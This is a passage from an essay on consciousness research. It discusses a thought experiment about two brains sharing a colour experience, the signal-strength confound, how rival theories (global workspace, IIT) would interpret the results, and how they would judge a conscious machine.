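Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, objects that this might remove part of what the researchers want to study. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, although their bones stay the same length. It would be silly to study the advantages of height only by comparing people with their evening selves, because that leaves out differences in bone length, which makes up most of height. Likewise, workspace theorists might regard the ability to tell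 colours apart as part of being conscious of them. Matthias Michel, whose work Schwitzgebel was criticising, replied that the gap between performance and experience is large in blindsight, and that many experiments compare conscious vision with hardly any vision. That is a good reason to try the matched settings on Ben, but the choice of method still depends on theory.

Suppose the results favoured sharing as strongly as they could. Ben's colour area is inactive and Ada's is active. He names colours equally well at both settings, and at one of them he reports a vivid red. Cochrane would conclude that there is one red, in Ada's cortex, and that both people have it. A workspace theorist who found a separate broadcast in each brain would count two experiences and say that Ben was rendering. A supporter of IIT's exclusion postulate would rule out sharing whatever the results were.

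If a machine took Ada's place, a theory of consciousness might settle the question before anyone switched on the cable. Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine needs a workspace that makes information available for flexible use and lets the machine monitor itself. They would look for those two properties in the machine, whatever Ben reported, while a supporter of IIT would examine its hardware.

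Researchers could first look for the right theory of consciousness by studying ordinary brains and cases such as blindsight, then apply it to the link. But *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review from July 2026, concludes that no theory yet explains consciousness completely, and lists what separates experience from sophisticated unconscious processing as an open question. If an engineer silences Ben's colour area and Ben says "red", the engineer can't interpret the result without an answer to that question.
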